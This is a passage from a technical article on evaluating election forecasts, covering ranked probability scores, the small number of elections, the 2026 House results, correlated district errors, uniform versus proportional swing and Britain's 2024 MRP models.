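RPS = Σ (F(k) − o_k)²

F(k) is the forecast probability that the party wins at most k seats, and o_k is 1 if that happened and 0 if it didn't. The sum runs over every possible k. Each term is a Brier score for one yes-or-no question. In the House, the question at k = 217 is whether the party wins a majority. Lower scores are better.

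Here are two forecasts for a legislature with three seats, all of which the party wins.

| Forecast | 0 seats | 1 seat | 2 seats | 3 seats | RPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 0.91 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.81 |

Forecast A gave the party a 10% chance of winning no seats, a 30% chance of at most one, and a 90% chance of at most two. None of these happened, so its ranked probability score is 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.9², or 0.91. Both forecasts gave the actual result a 10% chance, so both have a logarithmic score of 2.30. A has the better ranked probability score because most of its probability was close to the result.

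If a forecaster puts all the probability on one total, the score is the number of seats by which that total is wrong. The score is proper, like the Brier score. A continuous version works for vote shares, and Ebanks and colleagues chart it for individual races on their forecast site.

### Decades of presidential elections

Better scoring methods draw more information from each election, but the number of elections remains small. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that there are too few elections for data to support presidential forecasters' claims of skill.

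They first calculate how long a forecaster would need to have a 95% chance of holding a better record than a pundit who guesses by flipping a coin. They assume that skill never changes and that elections are independent, which makes every election as informative as possible. A forecaster who picks the winner 95% of the time needs six elections, or 24 years. One who is right 75% of the time, FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years. One who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

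Part of that wait comes from the pundit's own luck. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs only nine elections to have a 95% chance of calling more than half correctly. Grimmer and colleagues make a stronger argument by comparing two competent forecasters. If the favorite always has an 89% chance of winning, and one forecaster says 89% while the other says 85%, the better forecaster needs 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better average Brier score.

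The forecaster who correctly said 89% gains 0.0104 on the other each time the favorite wins and gives up 0.0696 each time the favorite loses, so one upset cancels the gain from almost seven wins. That forecaster therefore stays ahead only if favorites lose less than 13% of the time. The true rate is 11%, and it takes hundreds of elections to distinguish 11% from 13%.

Each presidential election provides about 50 state results, but using them to tell two forecasts apart can still take decades. Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and simulated thousands of years of elections from it. Although this made FiveThirtyEight's forecast perfect by construction, they needed 84 years of state Brier scores to distinguish it from *The Economist*'s. Using errors in the electoral vote, they needed more than 4,000 years. They add that a forecaster can do better on the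 average state and still do worse nationally, because a few large swing states decide the election.

Correlation between places is the main obstacle. If a forecaster calls N places in each of T elections, and s² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

s²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + s²ρ/T

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same election. More places shrink the first term, but only more elections shrink the second.

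The records of real forecasts are just as inconclusive. Poll-based forecasts of the presidential vote were more accurate than the average forecast from economic and political fundamentals in 2008 and 2012, but less accurate in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error was 0.9 points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 points for the fundamentals average.

### How far district results help

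*Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) partly answers this argument. It rejects the idea that statisticians have little to contribute when they have observed few cases, and uses forecasting models to estimate the probability that one vote decides an election, even though that had never happened. The same approach works for a rare seat total, because a forecaster can build its probability from national swings and district errors, and past elections provide data on both.

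Gelman and colleagues explain how to estimate a probability, but Grimmer and colleagues ask how anyone would know that the estimate was right. District data help answer the second question because analysts can use them to test parts of the model separately. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* cites an earlier version of Grimmer and colleagues' argument when it introduces its test on thousands of House races.

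How much the races help depends on ρ. In the earlier example of 100 districts like Georgia's 12th, the shared swing creates a correlation of about 0.07 between upsets, so even an unlimited number of such districts provides no more information than about 15 independent ones. The 27 elections would then provide as much information as about 400 independent tests, far more than 27 but far fewer than 10,778. An analyst who first subtracts each year's swing removes most of the correlation and can test the district error on thousands of nearly independent results, but still has only 27 observations of the swing itself.

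The odds of a majority can be tested only against the national results of several elections. District data alone cannot validate them because, as Decision Desk HQ's method shows, two forecasters could have identical, perfectly calibrated district probabilities and still disagree about whether a party's chance of a majority is 84% or 98%.

Grimmer and colleagues also doubt that success in forecasting congressional races is strong evidence of skill in forecasting presidential ones. This objection doesn't apply to a House forecaster, who tests and forecasts the same kind of election. But their warning about changing conditions still applies, because a model that performs well on elections from the 1980s can fail under today's politics.

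### The 2026 election

The election of November 3, 2026 added a surprising new observation. By November 22, the Democrats had won at least 258 seats, their most since 1992, according to PBS News. Ten days after the election, with counting unfinished, Morris (2026) wrote in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that they were on track to win the national vote by about 14 points. Generic-ballot polls from the last three weeks had put them ahead by about nine. Morris attributes most of the miss to turnout, saying that pollsters reached a representative public but misjudged who would vote.

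All the leading forecasters had favored the Democrats. Morris and Marriner's final forecast, *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (2026), gave the party a 99% chance of winning the House, although FiftyPlusOne's later comparison lists 98%. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* also gave 99%. The LogisTiCC forecast gave Republicans about a 5% chance when a late-night television host quoted it, according to Ebanks's *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* (2026). The lowest odds, 83%, came from a smaller site, in Call the Map's *House forecast* (2026). Two weeks before the election, the Cook Political Report, which rates races by expert judgment, expected a net Democratic gain of 10 to 20 seats, according to News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026).

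The forecasts of the seat total were all too low, but some ranges were wide enough to include the result.

| Forecast | Date | Democratic seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FiftyPlusOne | August | 211 to 253 |
| Cook Political Report | Mid-October | 225 to 235 |
| Call the Map | October 31 | 212 to 261 (80% range), average 236 |
| Ebanks and colleagues | Final | Median of 239 if the polls were right |
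| Result | November 22 | At least 258 |

Nearly all of the error came from the national vote. Ebanks and colleagues expected the Democrats to win 54.1% of the two-party vote, but a 14-point lead means about 57%. At 7.8 seats per point, the extra 2.9 points would add about 23 seats and raise their forecast from 239 to 262. If the final count is 258, the error from converting votes to seats is four seats, less than one standard deviation.

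This calculation is rough because the 7.8 comes from the maps before the mid-decade redistricting. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, reports that both FiftyPlusOne and Ebanks and colleagues thought the Democrats needed a lead of about four points, or 52% of the vote, to win half the seats. Going from 218 seats at 52% to 239 at 54.1% implies about ten seats per point. At that rate, the forecast for 57% would be 268 seats and the conversion error would be ten seats. In both calculations, the national error is larger than the total error because the conversion error partly offsets it.

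The result was unusual but within the range Ebanks and colleagues had allowed for. They forecast a lead of 8.2 points and gave a 13% chance that the actual lead would be within half a point of that, which implies a standard deviation of about three points for a normal distribution. The actual lead was about 1.9 standard deviations above the forecast, and a miss at least that large, in either direction, has a probability of about 6%. The seat total was less surprising. A median of 239 and a 5% chance of a Republican majority imply a standard deviation of about 13 seats, so the actual total of 258 was about 1.5 standard deviations above the median.

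These comparisons are more informative than ranking forecasters by the odds they gave the winning party. After the election, Morris scored each forecaster's odds of a Democratic House and put his own site first, with a Brier score of 0.0003, and Decision Desk HQ last, with 0.026. With one event, the Brier score is the square of the probability given to the losing side, so whoever gave the winner the highest probability comes first, and a forecast of 100% would have beaten them all. Morris acknowledges that very small differences in modeling could have changed which forecast looked best.

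A Democratic victory is only 1.17 times as likely under a 98% forecast as under an 84% one (0.98/0.84). If both forecasters repeated these probabilities at every election and the favorite always won, it would take 20 elections, or 40 years, for the results to be 20 times as likely under the more confident forecasts.

The ranked probability score can rank two forecasts in the opposite order from the Brier score for the majority. Call the Map's forecast is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 19 seats. Against a result of 258, its ranked probability score is about 14. A forecast with the same average and half the standard deviation would have given the Democrats a 97% chance of a majority instead of 83%, and so would have had a better Brier score. But its ranked probability score would have been worse, about 17, because it gave so little probability to a result as high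 as 258.

The size of the polling miss is also a reason to doubt the highest odds. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) reports that Morris wrote on election day that no House polling miss had ever been large enough to save the Republican majority. The Democrats led the polls by nine points and needed a lead of four, so the Republicans could have kept the House only with a miss of about five points. The polls did miss by about five points, but they underestimated the Democrats. An equal miss in the other direction would have made control of the House a toss-up.

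Ebanks and colleagues put the median polling error since 1950 at two points on the margin. If errors are normally distributed, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about three points, which would have given the Democrats about a 95% chance. A forecaster would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 points to get 98% from the same nine-point lead. One election isn't enough to show that 2.4 points is too small, but adding a five-point miss to the record of the 19 earlier midterms raises the standard deviation from 3.0 points to 3.1, which would have lowered the Democrats' chance by about half a percentage point.

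## When swing is not uniform

Many election surprises affect more than one district but not the whole country. Bendekgey thinks the easiest explanation for the seats that Bafumi and colleagues' forecast missed in 2018 is that voters in some regions or demographic groups swung further left than average. Swing can also depend on a party's earlier strength, so that the party loses the most support where it was strongest. In both cases, similar districts have similar errors, which a model with independent district errors cannot represent.

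### Thirty similar seats

Suppose a party has a baseline of 50% in each of 30 seats with similar populations. The forecaster knows that the national swing is zero, and each district's error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, or about five percentage points. If the errors are independent, the number of seats the party wins has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.25), or about 2.7.

Now split each error into two parts. One part, with a standard deviation of 0.12, is the same in all 30 seats, and the other, with a standard deviation of 0.16, is separate in each. Because 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.2², each district is exactly as uncertain as before. But the errors in any two districts now have a correlation of 0.12²/0.2², or 0.36, and the party's chance of winning both seats in a pair rises from 25% to

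1/4 + arcsin(0.36)/2π = 30.9%

The covariance between two wins is therefore 0.0586. Counting each pair in both orders gives 30 × 29 = 870 covariances, so the variance of the seat total is 7.5 + 870 × 0.0586 = 58.5.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning each seat | 50% | 50% |
| Expected seats | 15 | 15 |
| Standard deviation of seats | 2.7 | 7.6 |
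| Chance of winning at least 22 | 0.8% | 23% |

Heavier tails would not have this effect, because each seat would still be an independent coin toss.

The shared error matters most late in a campaign. If the national vote is uncertain by 1.1 points on the eve of a House election, the national swing and independent district errors give the seat total a standard deviation of about 10.1 seats. Adding the error shared by one such group raises it to 12.4. When the swing is unknown, the same addition raises it only from 23.4 to 24.5.

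### Finding patterns in the errors

An analyst looks for shared errors by plotting the residuals (the estimated district errors) against baseline, region and demographic variables such as education. If the model is right, the points scatter around zero everywhere. A region whose points are mostly above zero swung differently from the others, and a slope against the baseline suggests that swing depended on earlier strength.

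That slope can mislead. If the analyst plots a party's new vote shares against its old ones, uniform swing gives a line with a slope of 1. Proportional swing gives a slope below 1 when the party loses votes and above 1 when it gains them. But chance also lowers the slope, because districts where the party was lucky last time tend to fall back. If true baselines have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits and each election's errors have one of 0.2, the expected slope on the logit scale is

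0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.9

even though the underlying swing is uniform. A losing party will then seem to have suffered mildly proportional losses. Averaging several past elections to get the baseline reduces this problem.

Regional averages are a more sensitive test for shared errors than individual residuals. In the example above, the average error across the 30 seats has a standard deviation of 0.037 logits if the errors are independent and 0.124 if they are partly shared. With nine regions and 23 elections, an analyst would have 207 such averages.

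Districts that move together may also straddle regional boundaries. Moran's I, a standard measure of correlation among neighbors, can detect this:

I = (N / Σw_ij) × (Σw_ij ε_i ε_j / Σε_i²)

Here ε_i is the residual in district i, and w_ij is 1 if districts i and j share a border and 0 otherwise. If four districts in a row have residuals of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, neighbors resemble each other and I is 0.4. If the same residuals come in the order +0.2, −0.2, +0.1, −0.1, I is −0.93. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the residuals among the districts thousands of times and recalculates I each time.

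Wolf's *Spatializing Partisan Gerrymandering Forensics* (2017) found significant spatial dependence in American swing, even after allowing for differences between places, but existing models of seats and votes were more robust to it than he expected. The 30-seat example suggests why, since the shared error changed only the spread of the seat total and left the expected number at 15.

To check the spread directly, an analyst can simulate each past election with the national swing fixed at its actual value, then divide the error in the seat total by the simulated standard deviation. Over many elections, these ratios should have a standard deviation of about 1. A value of 1.6 would suggest that groups of districts had moved together. With 20 elections, the estimate has a standard error of about 16%, so this check can detect only large problems.

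### Repairs and their cost

The simplest repair is to add a regional swing, δ_rt, for each region r in each election:

logit(y_it) = α_i + β_t + δ_rt + ε_it, with δ_rt ~ N(0, σ_δ²)

Two districts in the same region now have a covariance of σ_β² + σ_δ², while two in different regions still have σ_β². In brms, this takes one more term, `(1 | region:year)`. With nine regions and 23 elections, the model estimates 207 regional swings, but a forecaster needs only their scale, σ_δ. If the regional swings are independent and well measured, the standard error of σ_δ should be about 5% of its value, compared with 18% for σ_β.

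When similar districts are scattered across the country, the modeler can add a covariate they share, such as the percentage of adults with a degree, and let its effect vary by year. Over 23 elections, that adds 23 coefficients plus their mean and standard deviation. LogisTiCC already treats its covariates this way. Because one of them is the previous vote, the model also lets swing depend on a party's earlier strength in the district.

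The most general alternative gives every pair of districts its own correlation, but the House has 94,395 pairs, far too many to estimate from a few dozen elections. A modeler can instead use a formula with two or three parameters that makes correlation fall with distance. Choosing the right kind of distance is difficult, because a suburb of Atlanta may vote more like a suburb of Phoenix than like the farmland nearby. FiftyPlusOne's model layers regional, state and demographic errors, a compromise between one shared swing and a correlation for every pair.

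None of these repairs can predict which region will swing unexpectedly. Without good regional polls, they only widen the forecast range of seats. Grenier (2025) writes in *Model Development Diary #1* that his model overestimated the Liberals and underestimated the Conservatives at Canada's last election, mostly because it could not account for trends within regions, which public polls barely showed. The results were still within the model's confidence intervals, but he decided to rebuild the model from scratch, beginning with the choice between uniform and proportional swing.

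### Uniform or proportional losses

If voters abandoned a party at the same rate everywhere, we would expect its losses in each seat to be proportional to its previous share there. Suppose a party falls from 45% to 24% nationally. Under uniform swing, it loses 21 points in every seat, which is 35% of its voters where it had 60% of the vote and 70% where it had 30%. There is no obvious reason for its supporters to leave at twice the rate in its weaker seats.

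British elections have nevertheless usually come closer to uniform swing. In *Why is the MRP so variable* (2024), Hanretty calls this an odd "stylised fact" and suggests that campaigns help produce it by teaching voters which parties can win locally. He fitted the same simple model to successive waves of the British Election Study, a long-running survey. In the first wave, more than a year before the 2015 election, an extra point of past Liberal Democrat support in a constituency predicted only a third of a point of current support, whereas uniform swing implies a full point. The figure rose much higher around elections and came close to a full point during the 2017 campaign.

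*How Swing Model Assumptions Shape Vote-to-Seat Predictions* (Erfort, Gschwend and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent comparison, tested uniform swing, proportional swing and several variants on eight German federal elections. The differences were generally modest, though the choice of rule affected the precision of predictions. In the paper's simulation, uniform swing did better when national swings were larger, when districts were less volatile relative to one another, and when there were more parties.

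The result for large swings is surprising, because a large uniform loss can push a party's projected vote share below zero. The German Free Democrats lost 9.8 points in 2013, more than their previous share in some districts. *Breaking the swingometer* (Fisher and Dibden, 2024) examines big losses in Britain and one in Canada, and these are mostly evidence against the result.

| Party and election | Fall in vote | Pattern |
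| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour, 1983 | 9 points | Fairly uniform |
| Conservatives, 1997 | 11 points | Mostly uniform |
| Conservatives, 1945 | 15 points | Somewhat proportional |
| Labour in Scotland, 2015 | 18 points | Broadly proportional |
| Progressive Conservatives, Canada, 1993 | 27 points | Worse than proportional in their strongest seats |

The Canadian party went from 169 seats to two. These are a few selected elections, and the Conservatives' broadly proportional losses in 1929 show that the pattern also depends on the politics of the time. But these elections are a good reason not to rely on uniform swing when a party is collapsing.

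Whether uniform or proportional swing fits simulated elections better can depend on how the simulated voters behave. *Multi-district preference modelling* simulates 100 districts in which new voters copy the preferences of existing ones. Uniform swing fitted better when voters copied only people in their own district, but proportional swing did when they had a one-in-ten chance of copying someone elsewhere. Evidence from real two-party elections is more favorable to uniform swing. *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states* cites a 2020 finding that proportional swing had three times the error of uniform swing in one database.

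### Why uniform swing often gets the total right

Uniform swing can be wrong in every region and still predict the right number of seats. Let region r have n_r districts and swing δ_r points more than the country. If the party gains m_r seats there for each extra point, the error in the predicted total is approximately

Σ m_r δ_r

The national swing is the average over all districts, so Σ n_r δ_r = 0. If marginal seats are spread evenly, m_r is proportional to n_r and the error is also zero. For example, suppose there are two regions with 200 districts each, and a party does two points better than the national swing in the first and two points worse in the second. If four seats change hands per point of swing in each region, the party wins eight more seats than uniform swing predicts in the first and eight fewer in the second, so the total is unchanged. If six seats change hands per point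 in the first region and two in the second, the party wins eight more seats overall than uniform swing predicts.

This cancellation helps explain the rule's small errors in 646 American state elections. Fisher and Dibden report that uniform swing has also been the better guide to the main British parties' seat totals since the war, which is why broadcasters built their election-night "swingometers" around it. Deviations can cancel even when a party's vote collapses. In 2015, the Liberal Democrats fell from 23.6% to 8.1% of the British vote. Proportional losses would have cost them every seat, but many of their MPs had strong personal followings. Where those MPs stood again, the party lost an average of 14.9 points instead of the 25.7 that its losses elsewhere implied. It won the same number of seats that uniform swing would have given it.

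Uniform swing fails when deviations from it are concentrated in marginal seats. In 1997, the Conservatives lost 171 seats, 43 more than they would have under uniform swing, largely because opposition voters switched to whichever party could beat the Conservatives locally.

### Models with several parties

Tactical switching of this kind is hard to represent with a two-party vote share. If a forecaster models each party's share separately, the predictions may not add up to 100%. For their 1999 model of British elections, Katz and King instead used log-ratios, the logarithms of each party's share divided by the share of a reference party. With y_ipt for party p's share and party 1 as the reference, the swing model becomes

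ln(y_ipt / y_i1t) = α_ip + β_pt + ε_ipt

With two parties, the log-ratio is the ordinary logit. With more than two, the forecaster adds the swings and errors to the log-ratios, takes exponentials, and divides by their total to get shares that sum to 100%. Suppose three parties have 40%, 35% and 25% in a district. With the first party as the reference, the log-ratios are −0.13 for the second and −0.47 for the third. If the second party's log-ratio rises by 0.2 and the third's falls by 0.1, the shares become 38%, 41% and 21%, and the second party wins the seat.

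The number of parameters rises quickly with the number of parties. Five parties need four log-ratios, and because these can move together, their national swings have four variances and six covariances, compared with one variance in a two-party model. The five-party model needs another ten parameters for the district errors.

Log-ratios also fail when a party has no candidate, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Linzer, in *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Multiparty Systems*, avoids this by modeling each combination of competing parties separately. In the Canadian election of 1979, 179 districts had three main parties, and another 103 also had a Social Credit candidate. For each group, he fitted a mixture of two multivariate normal distributions to the log-ratios and the number of votes cast. He then simulated elections as follows:

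1. Choose one of the two distributions at random, according to their estimated weights.
2. Draw a district's turnout and log-ratios from it, and convert the log-ratios to vote shares.
3. Repeat until there are 179 districts of the first kind and 103 of the second.
4. Add up each party's votes and seats.

Across 50,000 simulated elections, a one-point change in a party's share of the national vote was associated with a change of about 2% of the seats for the Liberals and Progressive Conservatives, but only 0.7% for Social Credit. In a two-party model, the figure would have to be the same for both parties.

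Canada voted again in 1980, allowing a limited test of Linzer's simulations, which implied that the Progressive Conservatives would lose an average of 0.8 points for each point the Liberals gained. The Liberals gained 4.4 points and the Progressive Conservatives lost 3.4, a ratio of 0.8. This tests how votes move between parties but not the odds of any seat total. The method needs only one election's results, but its simulated districts are anonymous and independent, so it cannot give a win probability for a particular district or estimate how large the next national swing might be.

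### Britain in 2024

Britain's 2024 general election was a severe test of uniform swing. Labour's share of the UK vote rose by only 1.6 points, but its seats doubled from 202 to 411. The Conservatives lost almost half their vote.

Before the election, applying uniform swing to the current polls gave the Conservatives about 190 seats, while constituency-level survey models gave them fewer than 100 on average. These models use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which estimates from a large survey how different kinds of people vote in different kinds of places, then adds up the estimates using each constituency's population. They also came closest to testing proportional swing, because they showed the Conservatives losing most heavily where they had been strongest.

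In *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, written the day after the vote, Hanretty (2024) compared uniform swing with the MRP model he had built for the pollster Survation. He applied uniform swing separately in England, Scotland and Wales, using the model's vote estimates. He also reran the model after reweighting its survey to match the actual national vote.

| Party | Result | Uniform swing | Survation's MRP | MRP with the actual national vote |
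| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | 411 | 379 | 470 | 406 |
| Conservative | 121 | 195 | 68 | 112 |
| Liberal Democrat | 71 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The first two forecasts were about equally bad on seat totals, with errors across all parties adding up to just over 150 seats for uniform swing and 146 for the MRP. But uniform swing came closer on Labour only because two errors offset each other. The survey put Labour's vote six points too high, and uniform swing still gave the party 32 seats too few, so it would have fallen even further short with the correct vote.

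The MRP's error came mainly from its estimate of the national vote. Correcting that estimate removed 64 of the model's Labour seats and left an error of five seats. The original forecast was also badly overconfident, with a 95% interval for Labour of 439 to 500 seats.

The difference between the two methods is clearer in individual constituencies. Hanretty calculated the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, across every party's share in every seat. It was 7.6 points for uniform swing and 5.6 for the MRP. Using the actual national vote instead of polls reduced the errors to 7.1 and 5.1, so better polling would not have closed the gap. Uniform swing predicted the Scottish and Welsh nationalist parties' shares more accurately than the MRP did, but its error on the Conservatives' share was nearly twice as large.

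MRP has a known tendency to flatten the differences between constituencies, which makes a party's losses look more proportional than they are. According to Focaldata's *Why are all the election MRPs so different*, some pollsters correct for this with algorithms, a process called "unwinding". Hanretty objects that pulling the estimates back toward uniform swing can hide a bad sample, since the two errors partly cancel in the seat total. After he corrected the national vote, his own model showed this flattening for Reform UK and the Greens but not for the three largest parties.

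Miori and Green explain in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* why the swing was so uneven. Labour lost votes in the safer seats it already held and gained votes in the marginal ones. Its share rose by 16.7 points in Scotland. Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters voted tactically where they thought the race was close, and Reform UK took enough Conservative votes for Labour to gain a handful of seats where Labour's share had fallen. Most of these deviations helped Labour in seats that could change hands, so they did not cancel out.

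The MRP models also shared some errors. *Election prediction models* compares 13 constituency forecasts and finds 12 seats where all of them named the wrong winner. Several of these seats, including Blackburn, Leicester South, and Dewsbury and Batley, had strong independent candidates who appealed largely to Muslim voters. A model with independent district errors would treat these upsets as unrelated, although they had a common cause.

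The same comparison shows that a forecast can come close on the seat total and still get many individual districts wrong. The *New Statesman*'s Britain Predicts model missed Labour's total by six seats, the smallest error of the 13, but predicted the wrong winner in 80 constituencies. It predicted Labour wins in 33 seats that the party lost and Labour losses in 26 that the party won. YouGov predicted the wrong winner in 53 seats, or 58 if its predicted ties count as mistakes, but it overestimated Labour's total by 19 because more of its mistakes were in the same direction.
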